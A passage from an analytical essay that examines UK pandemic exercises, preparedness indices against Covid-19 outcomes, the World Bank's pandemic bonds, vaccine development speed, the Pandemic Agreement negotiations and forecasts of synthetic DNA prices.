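Alice was a small exercise, but its participants asked the right questions. They discussed how South Korea had handled MERS the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people, and debated whether isolation should be voluntary or compulsory. They agreed on 12 actions, including a diagnostic test with a plan for scaling it up, a briefing paper on South Korea and an analysis of the costs and benefits of quarantine. The department did not assign the actions to anyone, and it never produced the South Korean paper or the quarantine plan. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, did not learn until 2022 that Alice had taken place.

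South Korea had meanwhile added isolation beds and built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly, and it used them in January 2020. In a review that September, the British department conceded that it might have started building testing systems sooner if it had understood the Asian responses earlier.

More than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus over three days in October 2016, including staff from 13 government departments and six prisons, according to Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017). The exercise simulated an influenza pandemic that affected up to half the population and caused 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. It started in the seventh week of the pandemic, so participants could not practise stopping the virus early. They worked on hospitals, social care and the handling of the dead. The organisers concluded that the UK's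 preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

Ministers responded at a committee meeting in February 2017, where they agreed to consider whether asking non-essential workers to stay at home would slow the virus, to plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and to look at more radical ways of controlling transmission. Officials set up the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to carry out the work, but the board left all three out of its plan. It did not meet for a year from November 2018, and the ministerial committee never met again.

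Neither exercise rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdown. Alice involved the right kind of virus, but on far too small a scale. Cygnus was large enough but began after the chance of containment had passed. Hallett found that nobody in the department or the agency had considered the two together and asked how the UK might halt a new disease capable of causing a pandemic.

### The officials' defence

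Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit responsible for the risk assessments from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that no government could plan for everything. Hammond said the system was meant to identify the capabilities the country needed and then adapt them quickly to whatever happened. Writing several scenarios for each pandemic risk would have taken more staff than the unit had.

Some of this is persuasive. Experts throughout the Western world advised that influenza was the greatest large-scale health threat, and Hallett accepted that it still is. Hallett also agreed with two expert witnesses that it would be unreasonable to expect full readiness for an epidemic of this size from an unknown pathogen. But there was little capacity to adapt, because Public Health England's laboratories and contact tracers could handle only small numbers of cases, and the government had to build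 mass testing almost from scratch. The government had also promised in the 2015 register that "SARS and pandemic influenza contingency plans" would serve for any emerging disease. When the inquiry asked for the national SARS plan, the government could not produce one, and Hallett was not satisfied that it had ever existed.

Several departments described Covid-19 as a "black swan", a catastrophe that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Hallett rejected this. SARS and MERS had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable, and the epidemiologist Jimmy Whitworth called it a "reasonable bet" before 2020.

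The UK government has since changed its method. Its 2022 assessment has more generic pandemic scenarios, and in July 2024 the government announced a review of national resilience in response to Hallett's report. Its *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) still describes Covid-19 as the most significant risk to have occurred in recent years.

### Scores for preparedness

British ministers could also take comfort from international assessments. In 2016 the World Health Organization began its Joint External Evaluations, in which visiting experts and a country's own officials score its ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks on a scale from 1 to 5. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and Johns Hopkins University published the Global Health Security Index, which ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second among 195 countries.

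Within months, researchers were comparing the scores with deaths. Kaiser, Chen and Gluckman (2021), in *Should policy makers trust composite indices?*, found that the ranking was roughly reversed, with the predicted top performers among the worst-hit countries. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (2020) found that the two measures agreed closely with each other, with a correlation of 0.82, but correlated only weakly with Covid-19 deaths per million people up to July 2020, at 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the evaluations. Both correlations with deaths were positive, so countries with better scores tended to have slightly more deaths.

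The date of the comparison matters a great deal. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, repeated it over time for the major EU countries and the UK. Early in the pandemic the correlation between score and death rate was 0.52, so countries rated as better prepared had higher death rates. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, as the index's makers would have expected. These countries are few and fairly similar, so the results may not hold for the rest of the world.

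Rich countries also have older populations and record deaths more completely. In *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022) used official counts, total excess deaths and a model-based measure of severity. They concluded that misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier epidemics largely explained why well-prepared countries seemed to do worse.

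*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) shows this most clearly, making the corrections one at a time. It estimates how a country's death rate 300 days after its first case changed with each 10% rise in its index score, holding national income constant.

| Measure of deaths | Change in death rate for each 10% rise in score | Range of uncertainty |
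|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 3% higher | 7% lower to 14% higher |
| Corrected for under-reporting | 7% lower | 17% lower to 4% higher |
| Corrected for under-reporting and age | 10% lower | 19% lower to no change |

The final result is barely distinguishable from no effect. The relationship was stronger at 100 days, when each 10% rise in the score was associated with a 16% lower fully corrected death rate. Of the WHO's measures, the score for detecting outbreaks was most strongly linked to lower death rates. However, the study used the 2021 edition of the index, whose compilers had already seen how countries responded to Covid-19. The study therefore supports the idea that preparedness helps, but it is not a clean test of the 2019 ranking.

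*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) studied 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. Even after adjusting for age and other differences, it found no meaningful association between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Infection rates were lower where people trusted their government and one another more. This is the larger study and covers a longer period, so any protective effect of high scores was probably modest.

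*Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases* compared the scores that 96 countries received in WHO evaluations from 2016 to 2019 with later outcomes. The scores had little predictive value for Covid-19 but were associated with lower mortality from other infectious diseases. The earlier studies reviewed in *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths* (Jain, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) had also linked higher scores to fewer deaths from communicable diseases. The evaluations may therefore have measured routine public health reasonably well, but not how a country would respond to an emergency on a new scale.

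In *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023) argued against discarding the scores on this evidence. Most of the critical studies used simple outcomes, such as total cases or deaths by a fixed date, and Goldschmidt's changing correlations show how much the choice of date can matter. A score can also help a country find gaps in its laboratories or surveillance even if it cannot forecast deaths.

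That is a reasonable defence of the scores as checklists, but governments also took them as assurance of readiness, which depends on using capacity as well as having it. Hallett observed that if anyone had asked what the UK was prepared for, the only answer would have been the 2011 strategy.

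## Emergency money and vaccine speed after Ebola

The Ebola epidemic in West Africa killed more than 11,300 people between 2014 and 2016, partly because international help came so late. The World Bank promised that money would reach the next outbreak almost at once. In the same years, vaccine specialists expected a vaccine against a new disease to take many years. When Covid-19 spread in 2020, the Bank's money arrived later than promised, but vaccines were ready much sooner than the specialists had expected.

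### The World Bank's promise

In October 2014, Jim Yong Kim, a physician who was then the World Bank's president, proposed an emergency fund. When it announced the idea, the Bank called the global response to Ebola "late, inadequate and slow" (World Bank, 2014). It launched the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility in May 2016, with a first $50 million from Japan. In *First-ever insurance and pandemic bonds will save lives and protect economies* (2016), the Bank estimated that if the facility had existed in mid-2014, it could have mobilised an initial $100 million as early as July. Money on that scale actually took three months longer, and Ebola cases rose tenfold in the meantime.

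Kim made bolder claims in person. He told the Guardian that such a delay need never happen again, according to KFF's summary of the interview in *Pandemic Financing Facility Will Help Stem Future Disease Outbreaks*. In a 2017 speech, he said that when Ebola next struck, "with the first case, we have a bunch of cash" to send out.

The Global Priorities Project welcomed the facility in January 2017 but thought it too small. It compared the facility's $500 million of insurance and $50–100 million cash fund with the $7 billion cost of the Ebola response and recovery. It recommended putting more money into the facility or into cash that the WHO could spend quickly.

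### How the insurance worked

The facility had two sources of money, which the Bank called windows. The cash window held donations, beginning with €50 million from Germany, and a committee of donors decided when to spend them. The insurance window was larger and was the main innovation.

Donor governments, at first Japan and Germany, paid the premiums to insure the world's poorest countries. To provide the cover, the Bank sold $320 million of catastrophe bonds in mid-2017. Investors in such bonds earn a high rate of interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. The Bank would repay them in July 2020 unless an outbreak met the conditions first, in which case it would give the money to affected countries as grants. Insurers added $105 million of cover through swaps, contracts under which they collected premiums and paid out only if an outbreak met the conditions.

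The World Bank (2017) split the cover into two classes, which insured against different diseases and paid different rates of interest on top of LIBOR, then a standard benchmark for loans between banks.

| | Bonds | Swaps | Diseases | Interest above LIBOR | Most that a coronavirus could release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | $225 million | $50 million | Influenza, coronaviruses | 6.5 points | $45.84 million |
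| Class B | $95 million | $55 million | Ebola and its relatives, coronaviruses, Lassa fever, Rift Valley fever, Crimean-Congo fever | 11.1 points | $150 million |

The last column shows why the Covid-19 payout was so small. According to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), a coronavirus outbreak could trigger payment of all of Class B but only 16.67% of Class A. The payout was therefore capped at $195.84 million, less than half of the $425 million total.

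For a coronavirus, an outbreak had to meet all of these conditions:

- at least 250 cases, and 250 deaths in countries eligible to borrow from the Bank;
- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began;
- laboratory confirmation of more than 20% of cases;
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries;
- exponential growth of cases in the Bank's borrowing countries, as calculated by AIR Worldwide, a risk-modelling firm in Boston.

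### What the facility would have paid for Ebola

Ebola had its own payout rules, which Strohecker set out for Reuters in 2019. The insurance would pay only if 20 people had died in each of two countries. It would then pay $45 million at 250 deaths, another $45 million at 750 and the remaining $60 million at 2,500.

Under these rules, the Bank's claim about 2014 was possible but optimistic. The WHO had counted 729 deaths in West Africa by 27 July, enough for the first $45 million of insurance money. Insurance payouts would not have passed $100 million until mid-September, when the count went above 2,500. To reach $100 million in July, the Bank would also have had to spend everything in the cash window. The Bank made the claim a year before it published the terms.

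The next Ebola outbreak killed almost 2,300 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo from 2018 to 2020. Because of the border rule, the insurance paid nothing, as only two people had died in neighbouring Uganda by August 2019. But the cash window provided $50 million for this outbreak in 2019, after providing $11.4 million for a smaller Congolese one in 2018.

Bangin Brim and Clare Wenham of the London School of Economics found that the insurance would have paid out for only two outbreaks since 2006: Rift Valley fever in 2006 and Ebola in 2014–16 (LSE, *World Bank pandemic financing scheme serves private sector interests*, 2019).

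### What it paid for Covid-19

Under the bonds' terms, the Covid-19 outbreak began on 31 December 2019, when China informed the WHO, and the 12-week wait ended on 24 March 2020. Cases first grew fast enough to meet the bonds' growth condition in the week beginning 31 March, but AIR Worldwide needed the following week's data to confirm this and did so on 16 April. That was 107 days after the start of the outbreak and five weeks after the WHO had called it a pandemic. By then the virus had killed almost 150,000 people, according to *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped* (Alloway, 2020).

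The facility paid the maximum of $195.84 million to 64 countries, in grants of $1 million to $15 million each. The World Bank's *Financial Intermediary Funds (FIFs)* page records that the insurers' share arrived on 24 April and the bondholders' share on 15 May. The countries had all their money by 30 September. The Bank did not renew the insurance when it expired in July 2020, and it closed the facility on 30 April 2021.

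The insurance, the larger part of the scheme, therefore did not pay out at the first case as Kim had promised. The Global Priorities Project was right about the scale. The Bank planned to spend up to $160 billion on Covid-19 over 15 months, about 800 times what the insurance paid. Over its whole life, the facility paid out about $257 million from its two windows combined.

### The dispute over the bonds

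Before anyone could test it, *Health as a "global public good"*, a 2017 article in the medical journal BMJ, warned that the facility might draw donors' money away from preventing outbreaks and overcharge them for cover.

In April 2020 Ritchie and Plant made the fullest economic case against it in the Center for Global Development's *A Good Idea Executed Badly*. They first criticized the delay, since a payout required a 12-week wait and then a growth calculation over two weeks of data, and so took at least 14 weeks. In 2014 the WHO's estimate of the monthly cost of an effective Ebola response rose about a hundredfold in roughly that time, from $5 million to $490 million.

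They also questioned whether the Bank needed insurance at all. Because insurers must cover their costs, a buyer should expect to lose money on average, so insurance makes sense only against losses the buyer could not easily bear. The premiums cost about $36 million a year, while the Bank's yearly spending had changed by more than the sum insured in eight of the previous nine years. Lawrence Summers, a co-author of the $570 billion estimate of what pandemic influenza costs each year, wrote in an email that buying this cover was "like me insuring my toaster".

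A rough calculation supports them on price. Neither of the two outbreaks that Brim and Wenham identified could have released more than $150 million. With the Covid-19 payout, the total from 2006 to 2020 would have been at most $496 million, while premiums at the same rate would have cost $540 million. Investors seem to have thought the terms generous, since demand for the bonds far exceeded supply.

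Estimates of how much the investors received differ. Brim and Wenham counted $114.5 million by mid-2019, Alloway reported $96 million in interest over the life of the bonds, and the Bank put the donors' total premiums at $107.2 million. By any of these figures, the poor countries eventually got more than the investors, but only because a pandemic came three months before the bonds expired.

Michael Bennett, who ran the Bank's derivatives business, defended the insurance to Reuters. He said the Bank had designed it for outbreaks that cross borders, and that rebuilding it around the latest outbreak might make it miss the next one. The Bank also said that the payout came early for the countries it covered, which had only 4,653 reported cases, or 0.62% of the world's total, when the outbreak met the conditions for payment. But those figures imply about 750,000 cases worldwide, which was the total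 at the end of March. By 24 April, when the first money arrived, those countries had 35,195 cases, according to Artemis, a trade publication on catastrophe bonds. That was nearly eight times as many, even though the countries were doing little testing.

Kim defended the sum as the most the Bank could raise at the time. Olga Jonas, an economist who had spent more than three decades at the Bank, replied that it already had billions available through its fund for the poorest countries. The $160 billion programme supports Jonas's argument.

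Insurance that pays automatically can still work. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, a Caribbean fund announced its payout within hours because its rule depended on the strength of the earthquake, which instruments measure immediately. The Bank's rules depended on counts of cases and deaths, which accumulate only as an outbreak gets out of control.

### How long a vaccine was expected to take

Vaccine specialists in these years expected development to be slow. A widely cited 2013 study by Pronker and colleagues put the average development time at 10.7 years. Bill Gates told the Munich Security Conference in February 2017 that a new vaccine could take up to ten years, and that stopping a fast-moving airborne disease would require one in 90 days or less. In January 2016, Anthony Fauci, then head of the US institute for infectious disease research, said he expected no widely available Zika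 vaccine that year and probably none for several more.

Governments and charities launched the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) at Davos in January 2017 with $460 million to pay for vaccines that companies had little commercial reason to develop. CEPI first aimed to develop two promising vaccine candidates against each of MERS, Lassa fever and the Nipah virus before any epidemic. Later that year, it asked developers for techniques that could produce doses for human trials within 16 weeks of choosing a vaccine's target.

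The table compares the vaccine with the Bank's insurance money, counting days from 31 December 2019.

| Day | Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 January | Scientists publish the genetic sequence of the virus |
| 55 | 24 February | The US company Moderna ships doses for a first human trial |
| 76 | 16 March | The first volunteer receives one |
| 107 | 16 April | AIR Worldwide confirms that the insurance must pay |
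| 136 | 15 May | The bondholders' money arrives |
| 274 | 30 September | The poorest countries have received all the insurance money |
| 337 | 2 December | The UK authorises the vaccine made by Pfizer and BioNTech |

The UK authorised a vaccine 326 days after the sequence was published. Russia had approved one in August, before any large trial. Moderna produced trial doses in about six weeks, well within CEPI's 16-week target, and its first volunteer was injected a month before the Bank's insurance was due to pay.

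Nobody met Gates's target of stopping a pandemic within 90 days. The ten-year figure was about eleven times too long for Covid-19, but Fauci's forecast for Zika was right. Progress on the three diseases on CEPI's first list was also slow. Five years after CEPI's launch, vaccine candidates against all three had reached human trials, but no regulator had licensed one.

### What made the speed possible

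Researchers had a head start because work on SARS and MERS had identified the spike protein, which coronaviruses use to enter cells, as the right target. By 2017 scientists had also worked out how to alter the protein so that it keeps the shape it has before it attaches to a cell. Pfizer and Moderna both used that alteration. Their vaccines use messenger RNA, which carries instructions for making a protein, so they mainly had to change the sequence to target a new virus.

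Developers also changed the order of the work. A company normally finishes one stage of testing before paying for the next, and expands production last, because most candidates fail. In 2020 governments and large companies accepted the risk of waste, so trial stages overlapped, factories made doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and regulators reviewed the data as it came in.

The pandemic itself shortened the trials because the disease was widespread. Researchers measure how well a vaccine works by comparing infections among people who received it and people who did not, so they have to wait until enough volunteers catch the disease. The Pfizer and BioNTech trial had about 44,000 volunteers and recorded 170 cases within months, 162 of them in the placebo group. The Zika epidemic faded before researchers could record enough infections to test their vaccines.

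Post-Ebola reforms also contributed. *Always Fighting the Last War?* (Bezruki and Moon, 2021) credited them with getting scientists to share knowledge and data substantially faster during outbreaks, and with creating new bodies such as CEPI to fund and coordinate research. CEPI paid Moderna to make its first trial doses, but it never had the money for large trials or mass production. Most of that money came from rich governments in 2020.

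The ten-year average therefore included years spent waiting for money, and sometimes for patients, as well as years of research. The specialists' forecasts were reasonable under ordinary conditions, but they did not cover how much faster the work could go if governments paid for everything at once, for a virus that researchers already partly understood.

### Why speed did not bring equal access

Rich governments that paid for vaccine development also bought the first doses. Gavi (an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries), CEPI and the WHO set up COVAX in 2020 to share doses worldwide. It aimed to deliver two billion by the end of 2021 but did not reach one billion until January 2022. It had started with too little money to compete for early orders, and in spring 2021 India restricted exports from COVAX's main supplier. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income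 countries had received a dose, compared with about three-quarters in rich countries.

Finance was also part of the problem here. Gavi has long used vaccine bonds, which raise cash immediately against donors' promises to pay over many years. Investors in them take little risk, unlike investors in the pandemic bonds. *The devil's in the detail*, a 2025 appraisal of such schemes, reports that vaccine bonds raised $975 million for COVAX. By the end of 2023, only about $248 million of it had reached the fund that bought doses for poorer countries.

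Bezruki and Moon called unequal access a "blindspot" of the post-Ebola reviews, a weakness that few people recognised at the time. Overlooking a problem is a more serious failure than not carrying out a recommendation. The reviewers saw outbreaks as a problem of weak health systems in poor countries, so they focused on helping those countries and gave little thought to a global shortage in which rich countries would compete for the same goods.

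### What became of the panels' recommendations

At least 40 reviews followed the epidemic, four of them from major international panels. A synthesis of seven leading reports, which Bezruki and Moon cite, found that their priorities were similar. The table compares the main priorities with what governments had done by the time Covid-19 arrived, based largely on Bezruki and Moon's evidence.

| Recommendation | What happened |
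|---|---|
| Build up national health systems and have outsiders assess them | Partly done. About half of WHO members had an external evaluation by March 2021, but only 13 countries had published the plans that were supposed to follow |
| Reward countries for reporting outbreaks early | Hardly done. The Bank's facility was the main new incentive, and China could not draw on it |
| Discourage needless limits on trade and travel | Not done. By the end of March 2020, 142 countries and territories had restricted travel |
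| Strengthen the WHO's emergency work | Done, with a new emergencies programme and a contingency fund, but on unstable funding |
| Pay for research on neglected epidemic diseases | Partly done, mostly for vaccines, with less for treatments and tests |

Governments found it easier to create a fund or a programme than to accept limits on their own conduct. The request for a WHO emergency centre, made by all the panels and endorsed by the Global Priorities Project, was largely met. Nobody created a penalty for hiding an outbreak or closing a border against the WHO's advice. The evaluations went ahead, but the Covid-19 comparisons showed that they predicted little about how countries would fare.

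### The Pandemic Agreement and vaccine funding in late 2026

After Covid-19, governments turned to the neglected question of access. On 20 May 2025 the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO describes as legally binding. Under its central bargain, countries where new pathogens appear would quickly share samples and genetic sequences. In return, participating manufacturers would offer the WHO 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation.

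The details belong in an annex that governments have still not finished, and countries cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts that annex. Negotiators missed their first target of May 2026. After two weeks of talks that November, they recommitted to a new target, and the Assembly is due to consider the text in May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on both access and benefit sharing, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026).

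Basic points were still open that autumn. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, described September talks on which pathogens the system should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part. Delegates told the Third World Network, the advocacy group Ramakrishnan was writing for, that they saw no reason to rush. But that month, in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026), one of the agreement's architects cautioned against delay. For now, the agreement does not oblige any company to share anything.

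Vaccine funding is still arriving, though in modest sums. In September, CEPI (2026) announced $240 million from Ethiopia, Norway and the UK for its 2027–2031 programme. In July, Gavi welcomed a US statement of intent to release $600 million that Congress had already approved for 2025 and 2026. The British government also backs the World Bank's proposed Day Zero Financing Framework, according to *UK Pledges Up to £100 Million to CEPI* (2026). The plan would let countries draw money for vaccines and treatments at the first warning signs, which is close to what Kim promised a decade earlier.

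An Ebola outbreak in Congo has again tested vaccine speed in 2026. It is caused by the Bundibugyo virus, which the licensed Ebola vaccines do not target. On 5 June, in Gavi's *From market failure to epidemic preparedness*, Kelland and Geddes described a joint plan in which CEPI would help pay for development and Gavi would help guarantee a market. By 13 September, a hundred days later, health authorities had confirmed more than 7,200 cases and over 3,500 deaths, but no vaccine had been licensed, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026). CEPI was backing five candidates. The newest, added in late August, had not yet finished laboratory and animal testing, according to CEPI's *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials* (2026).

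## Forecasts that synthetic DNA would keep getting cheaper

Moderna could start on its vaccine in January 2020 without a sample of the virus, because suppliers can make DNA to order from a sequence alone. Writers on catastrophic risk worried that attackers could use the same ability, and they took the falling price of DNA as a warning sign. Whether cheaper DNA makes attacks easier is a separate question. The forecast that prices would keep falling is easy to check against suppliers' price lists, but the result depends heavily on the unit, the product and the starting year.

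### Reading and writing DNA

A strand of DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called bases. DNA normally has two matching strands, and each base on one pairs with a base on the other to form a base pair. Sequencing is reading the order of the bases in an existing molecule. Gene synthesis is chemically making DNA with a chosen order of bases. The standard chemistry is decades old and works well only for short strands, called oligos. Suppliers join many oligos to make genes, which usually run from a few hundred to several thousand base pairs.

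Rob Carlson, an American biotechnology analyst, keeps the best-known record of the cost of reading and writing DNA. Carlson began collecting figures in the summer of 2000 to forecast where the industry was heading. Hardly anyone had published any, so Carlson phoned people to ask how much time and effort they were putting in, and searched journal articles and technical notes for data on how their machines performed. One reviewer of the first paper, published in 2003, was "unaware of any data suggesting that sequencing is improving exponentially". By Carlson's account, the writer Stewart Brand began calling the graphs "Carlson curves" soon after attending an early presentation of the data, and a 2006 article in The Economist popularized the name.

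The table gives Carlson's prices for gene synthesis, with the average yearly fall worked out from them.

| Year | Price per base | Average fall per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | $4.00 | |
| 2009 | $0.39 | 32% |
| 2014 | $0.15 | 17% |
| 2016 | $0.03 | 55% |
| 2017 | $0.02 | 33% |

Over the whole period the price fell 200-fold, but very unevenly. The series stops in 2017.

### A 2009 citation for a 2017 claim

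In January 2017 the Global Priorities Project wrote that making a pathogen capable of derailing humanity's future would be "close to impossible at present". It added that "the cost of the technology is falling rapidly" and that expertise and modern laboratories were becoming easier to find. Its only evidence for the falling cost was an endnote citing Carlson's *The changing economics of DNA synthesis* (2009), which was more than seven years old by then.

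Carlson had repeatedly said that the fall in prices had slowed. In 2013, on the blog synthesis, Carlson blamed weak competition for a "stagnation in price decreases" and referred readers to a Nature Biotechnology article on the subject. The Global Priorities Project apparently cited the same article as evidence of a rapid fall. In February 2014 Carlson wrote on the blog that prices "have stopped falling precipitously", and that anyone who heard that costs were falling exponentially could politely refer the speaker to the data.

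The most specific statement came on 9 March 2016, ten months before the Global Priorities Project published its claim. In *On DNA and transistors*, Carlson (2016) used figures from the share prospectus of GenScript, a large supplier of synthetic genes, and put the fall in gene prices at 15% every three to four years, or only about 5% a year.

The Global Priorities Project was nonetheless right about prices when it wrote, although the source it relied on could not have supported the claim. In Carlson's later table, the price falls by 80% between 2014 and 2016 and by another third in 2017, so the estimate of 5% a year was out of date almost as soon as Carlson posted it. The estimate was also low for the years just before, as the same table has the price falling from $0.20 in 2012 to $0.15 in 2014, or 13% a year.

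### What a gene costs in 2026

Carlson counts single bases, while suppliers usually quote base pairs. GenScript reported an average price of $0.34 per base pair for 2014. Carlson thought that figure was much too high for a price per base and halved it to $0.17, because each pair contains two bases.

Suppliers also sell two products, gene fragments and finished or "clonal" genes. A gene fragment is a loose piece of double-stranded DNA, which arrives quickly but contains occasional errors. Twist Bioscience's *Gene Synthesis* page gives an error rate of one in 7,500. The customer usually has to insert the fragment into a plasmid, a ring of DNA that bacteria will copy, and then look for a copy without mistakes. With a clonal gene, the supplier has already done that work and checked the sequence.

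The table gives list prices per base pair. GenScript's fragment price comes from an offer to Pennsylvania State University for 2024–25, and its gene price was recorded in August by BioBricks' *The research synthesis price index* (2026).

| Supplier | Date | Fragments or other linear DNA | Finished genes in a plasmid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twist Bioscience | November 2026 | $0.07–0.09 | $0.09–0.23, plus $35–75 for cloning |
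| IDT | July 2025 | from $0.07 | |
| Elegen | January 2026 | from $0.07 | from $0.12 |
| GenScript | 2024–26 | $0.07–0.08 | $0.15 |

BioBricks gives a median of $0.11 per base pair for the four suppliers in its index, but that figure combines Twist's price for fragments with GenScript's price for genes. GenScript also advertises finished genes at a flat price starting at $89, so a price per base pair is meaningless for small orders.

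A gene of 1,500 base pairs, or 3,000 bases, can code for a protein of about 500 amino acids. As a Twist fragment, it costs $105 (1,500 × $0.07), or 3.5 cents per base. As a finished gene, it costs $170 (1,500 × $0.09, plus $35 for the cheapest cloning option), or 5.7 cents per base. A difficult sequence of the same length in the customer's own plasmid would cost $255.

At Carlson's prices, the same 3,000 bases would have cost $12,000 in 2003, $1,170 in 2009, $450 in 2014 and $60 in 2017. A laboratory ordering one gene at list price today pays much less than in 2014 but more than Carlson's price for 2017.

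Genes have probably not become so much more expensive since 2017, because Carlson drew on interviews as well as price lists, and large customers pay less than the list price. GenScript offered Pennsylvania State University 20% off its fragments, which made the cheapest 2.8 cents per base. Twist's accounts are further evidence. According to Instrument Business Outlook's *Twist Bioscience to Go Public* (2018), the company took in $17.0 million in the first nine months of its 2018 financial year, 70% of it from genes, and shipped 176,292 genes, which works out to about $68 each. If the average gene had between 1,000 and 1,500 base pairs, customers paid 2.3 to 3.4 cents per base, close to Carlson's figures for 2016 and 2017. One customer, the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, accounted for 32% of Twist's sales.

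A second complication is that Carlson may not have halved every price. *A New Tool for Synthetic Biology Researchers* (Labmate Online, 2012) lists IDT's new fragments at $99 for up to 500 base pairs, or just under $0.20 per pair. Two years later, Carlson quoted the longer fragments at about $0.15 "per base". Read literally, that is $0.30 per base pair, about 50% more than the launch price, so Carlson must have meant base pairs. If the table's figures up to 2014 are also per base pair and the later ones are per single base, part of the sharp drop after 2014 comes from a change of unit. The gap between Carlson's 2017 price and today's list prices would stay the same.

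### Why the starting year decides the verdict

Today's list prices are $0.07 to $0.15 per base pair, or 3.5 to 7.5 cents per base. That is 53 to 114 times cheaper than Carlson's price for 2003, an average fall of 16–19% a year. Prices have fallen by an average of 9–13% a year since 2009 and 6–11% a year since 2014, but they are roughly two to four times higher than in 2017.

A cleaner test follows one supplier's product through time and leaves Carlson's series out.

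| Product | Earlier price per base pair | Later price per base pair | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDT fragments | just under $0.20 (April 2012) | from $0.07 (July 2025) | 8% lower |
| GenScript genes | $0.34 (2014) | $0.15 (August 2026) | 7% lower |
| Twist finished genes, up to 1,800 base pairs | $0.09 (2020) | $0.09 (November 2026) | none |

GenScript's 2014 price was an average and its current one is an advertised minimum, so the true fall was probably smaller. Twist's 2020 price comes from its share filing, reproduced in CapEdge's *Synthetic biology products*. That price hasn't changed, but six years of inflation have made it a little cheaper in real terms, and standard delivery now takes 10 working days instead of 11 to 17. A forecast made in March 2016 using Carlson's 5% a year would still have come close to the change in list prices since then, despite the plunge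 in between.

It is fair to judge the Global Priorities Project from January 2017. It wrote in the present tense that the price was falling, which was true of the previous two years. It also used the price to argue that states and perhaps terrorist groups "could eventually gain" the means to make such pathogens. That argument works only if the price keeps falling, and the fall has mostly stopped. A government that took the sentence as a forecast, and assumed the 2014–2017 decline of about 49% a year would continue, would have expected DNA to cost less than a hundredth of a cent per base by the end of 2026. The cheapest list price is several hundred times that.

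### Why writing DNA stopped getting much cheaper

Carlson's main explanation is that demand for synthetic DNA is low. According to the market research in GenScript's prospectus, world sales of synthetic genes were $137 million in 2014, well under half the $350 million Carlson had estimated from conversations in the industry. Four or five companies were competing for these sales. GenScript, which said it was the largest, earned $35 million.

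The market for synthetic DNA stayed small because selling more of a product made with it does not require buying more DNA, whereas every new phone needs billions of new transistors. Chipmakers sold so many more transistors each year that their revenue grew even as the price of each one collapsed, and that revenue paid for the next generation of factories. A company that makes a drug or a chemical in engineered cells needs many versions of a gene while it experiments, but only one copy of the final sequence, which the cells duplicate as they grow. The product may earn billions of dollars without the company ever ordering the gene again. Carlson thinks the industry needs a business in which the value of the product depends on how many bases it contains, and considers data storage in DNA the most likely candidate.

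Cheaper genes didn't bring in many new customers either, in Carlson's view. People in the industry had predicted for a decade that once prices fell far enough, laboratories would give up cloning, the slower method of copying and splicing genes by hand, on which they spent about $3 billion a year. But in 2016 synthetic genes took weeks or months to arrive, and a laboratory saves nothing if its staff have to wait for them. Price mattered even less to companies. Carlson pointed out in 2013 that a corporate scientist would welcome a cut in a project's DNA bill from $50,000 to $500, but worries more about the $50 million it costs to turn the result into a product.

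Carlson observed in 2014 that labour, rent and equipment had come to account for more of the cost of making an oligo than the chemicals did. Within limits, an oligo therefore cost about the same whatever its length. Carlson expected oligo prices to fall little further unless someone eliminated the human labour or replaced the old chemistry.

Suppliers often sold below cost. Some used cheap genes to attract customers for other services, or to keep their factories busy enough for their own research. Others lost money, and most of the companies that once sold gene synthesis have gone bankrupt or been absorbed by larger firms. Twist had accumulated losses of $191.1 million by mid-2018, when it was selling genes for about $68 each. Selling below cost helps explain Carlson's low prices for 2016 and 2017, and why they might not last. Carlson expected prices to rise occasionally, when sellers could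 no longer afford their losses or had fewer rivals, and warned that there was "no technological determinism" in the curves.

Carlson's doubts about demand have held up less well. The prospectus forecast that gene sales would grow by 14.7% a year from 2015 to 2019. With prices falling 5% a year, the number of genes shipped would have to grow by about 20% annually, and Carlson thought few customers were expanding that fast. Twist alone then doubled its shipments in a year. It shipped 176,292 genes in nine months, compared with perhaps a million from the whole industry in 2014. This showed there was demand for cheap genes, though Twist was selling them at a loss.

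### Reading DNA kept getting cheaper

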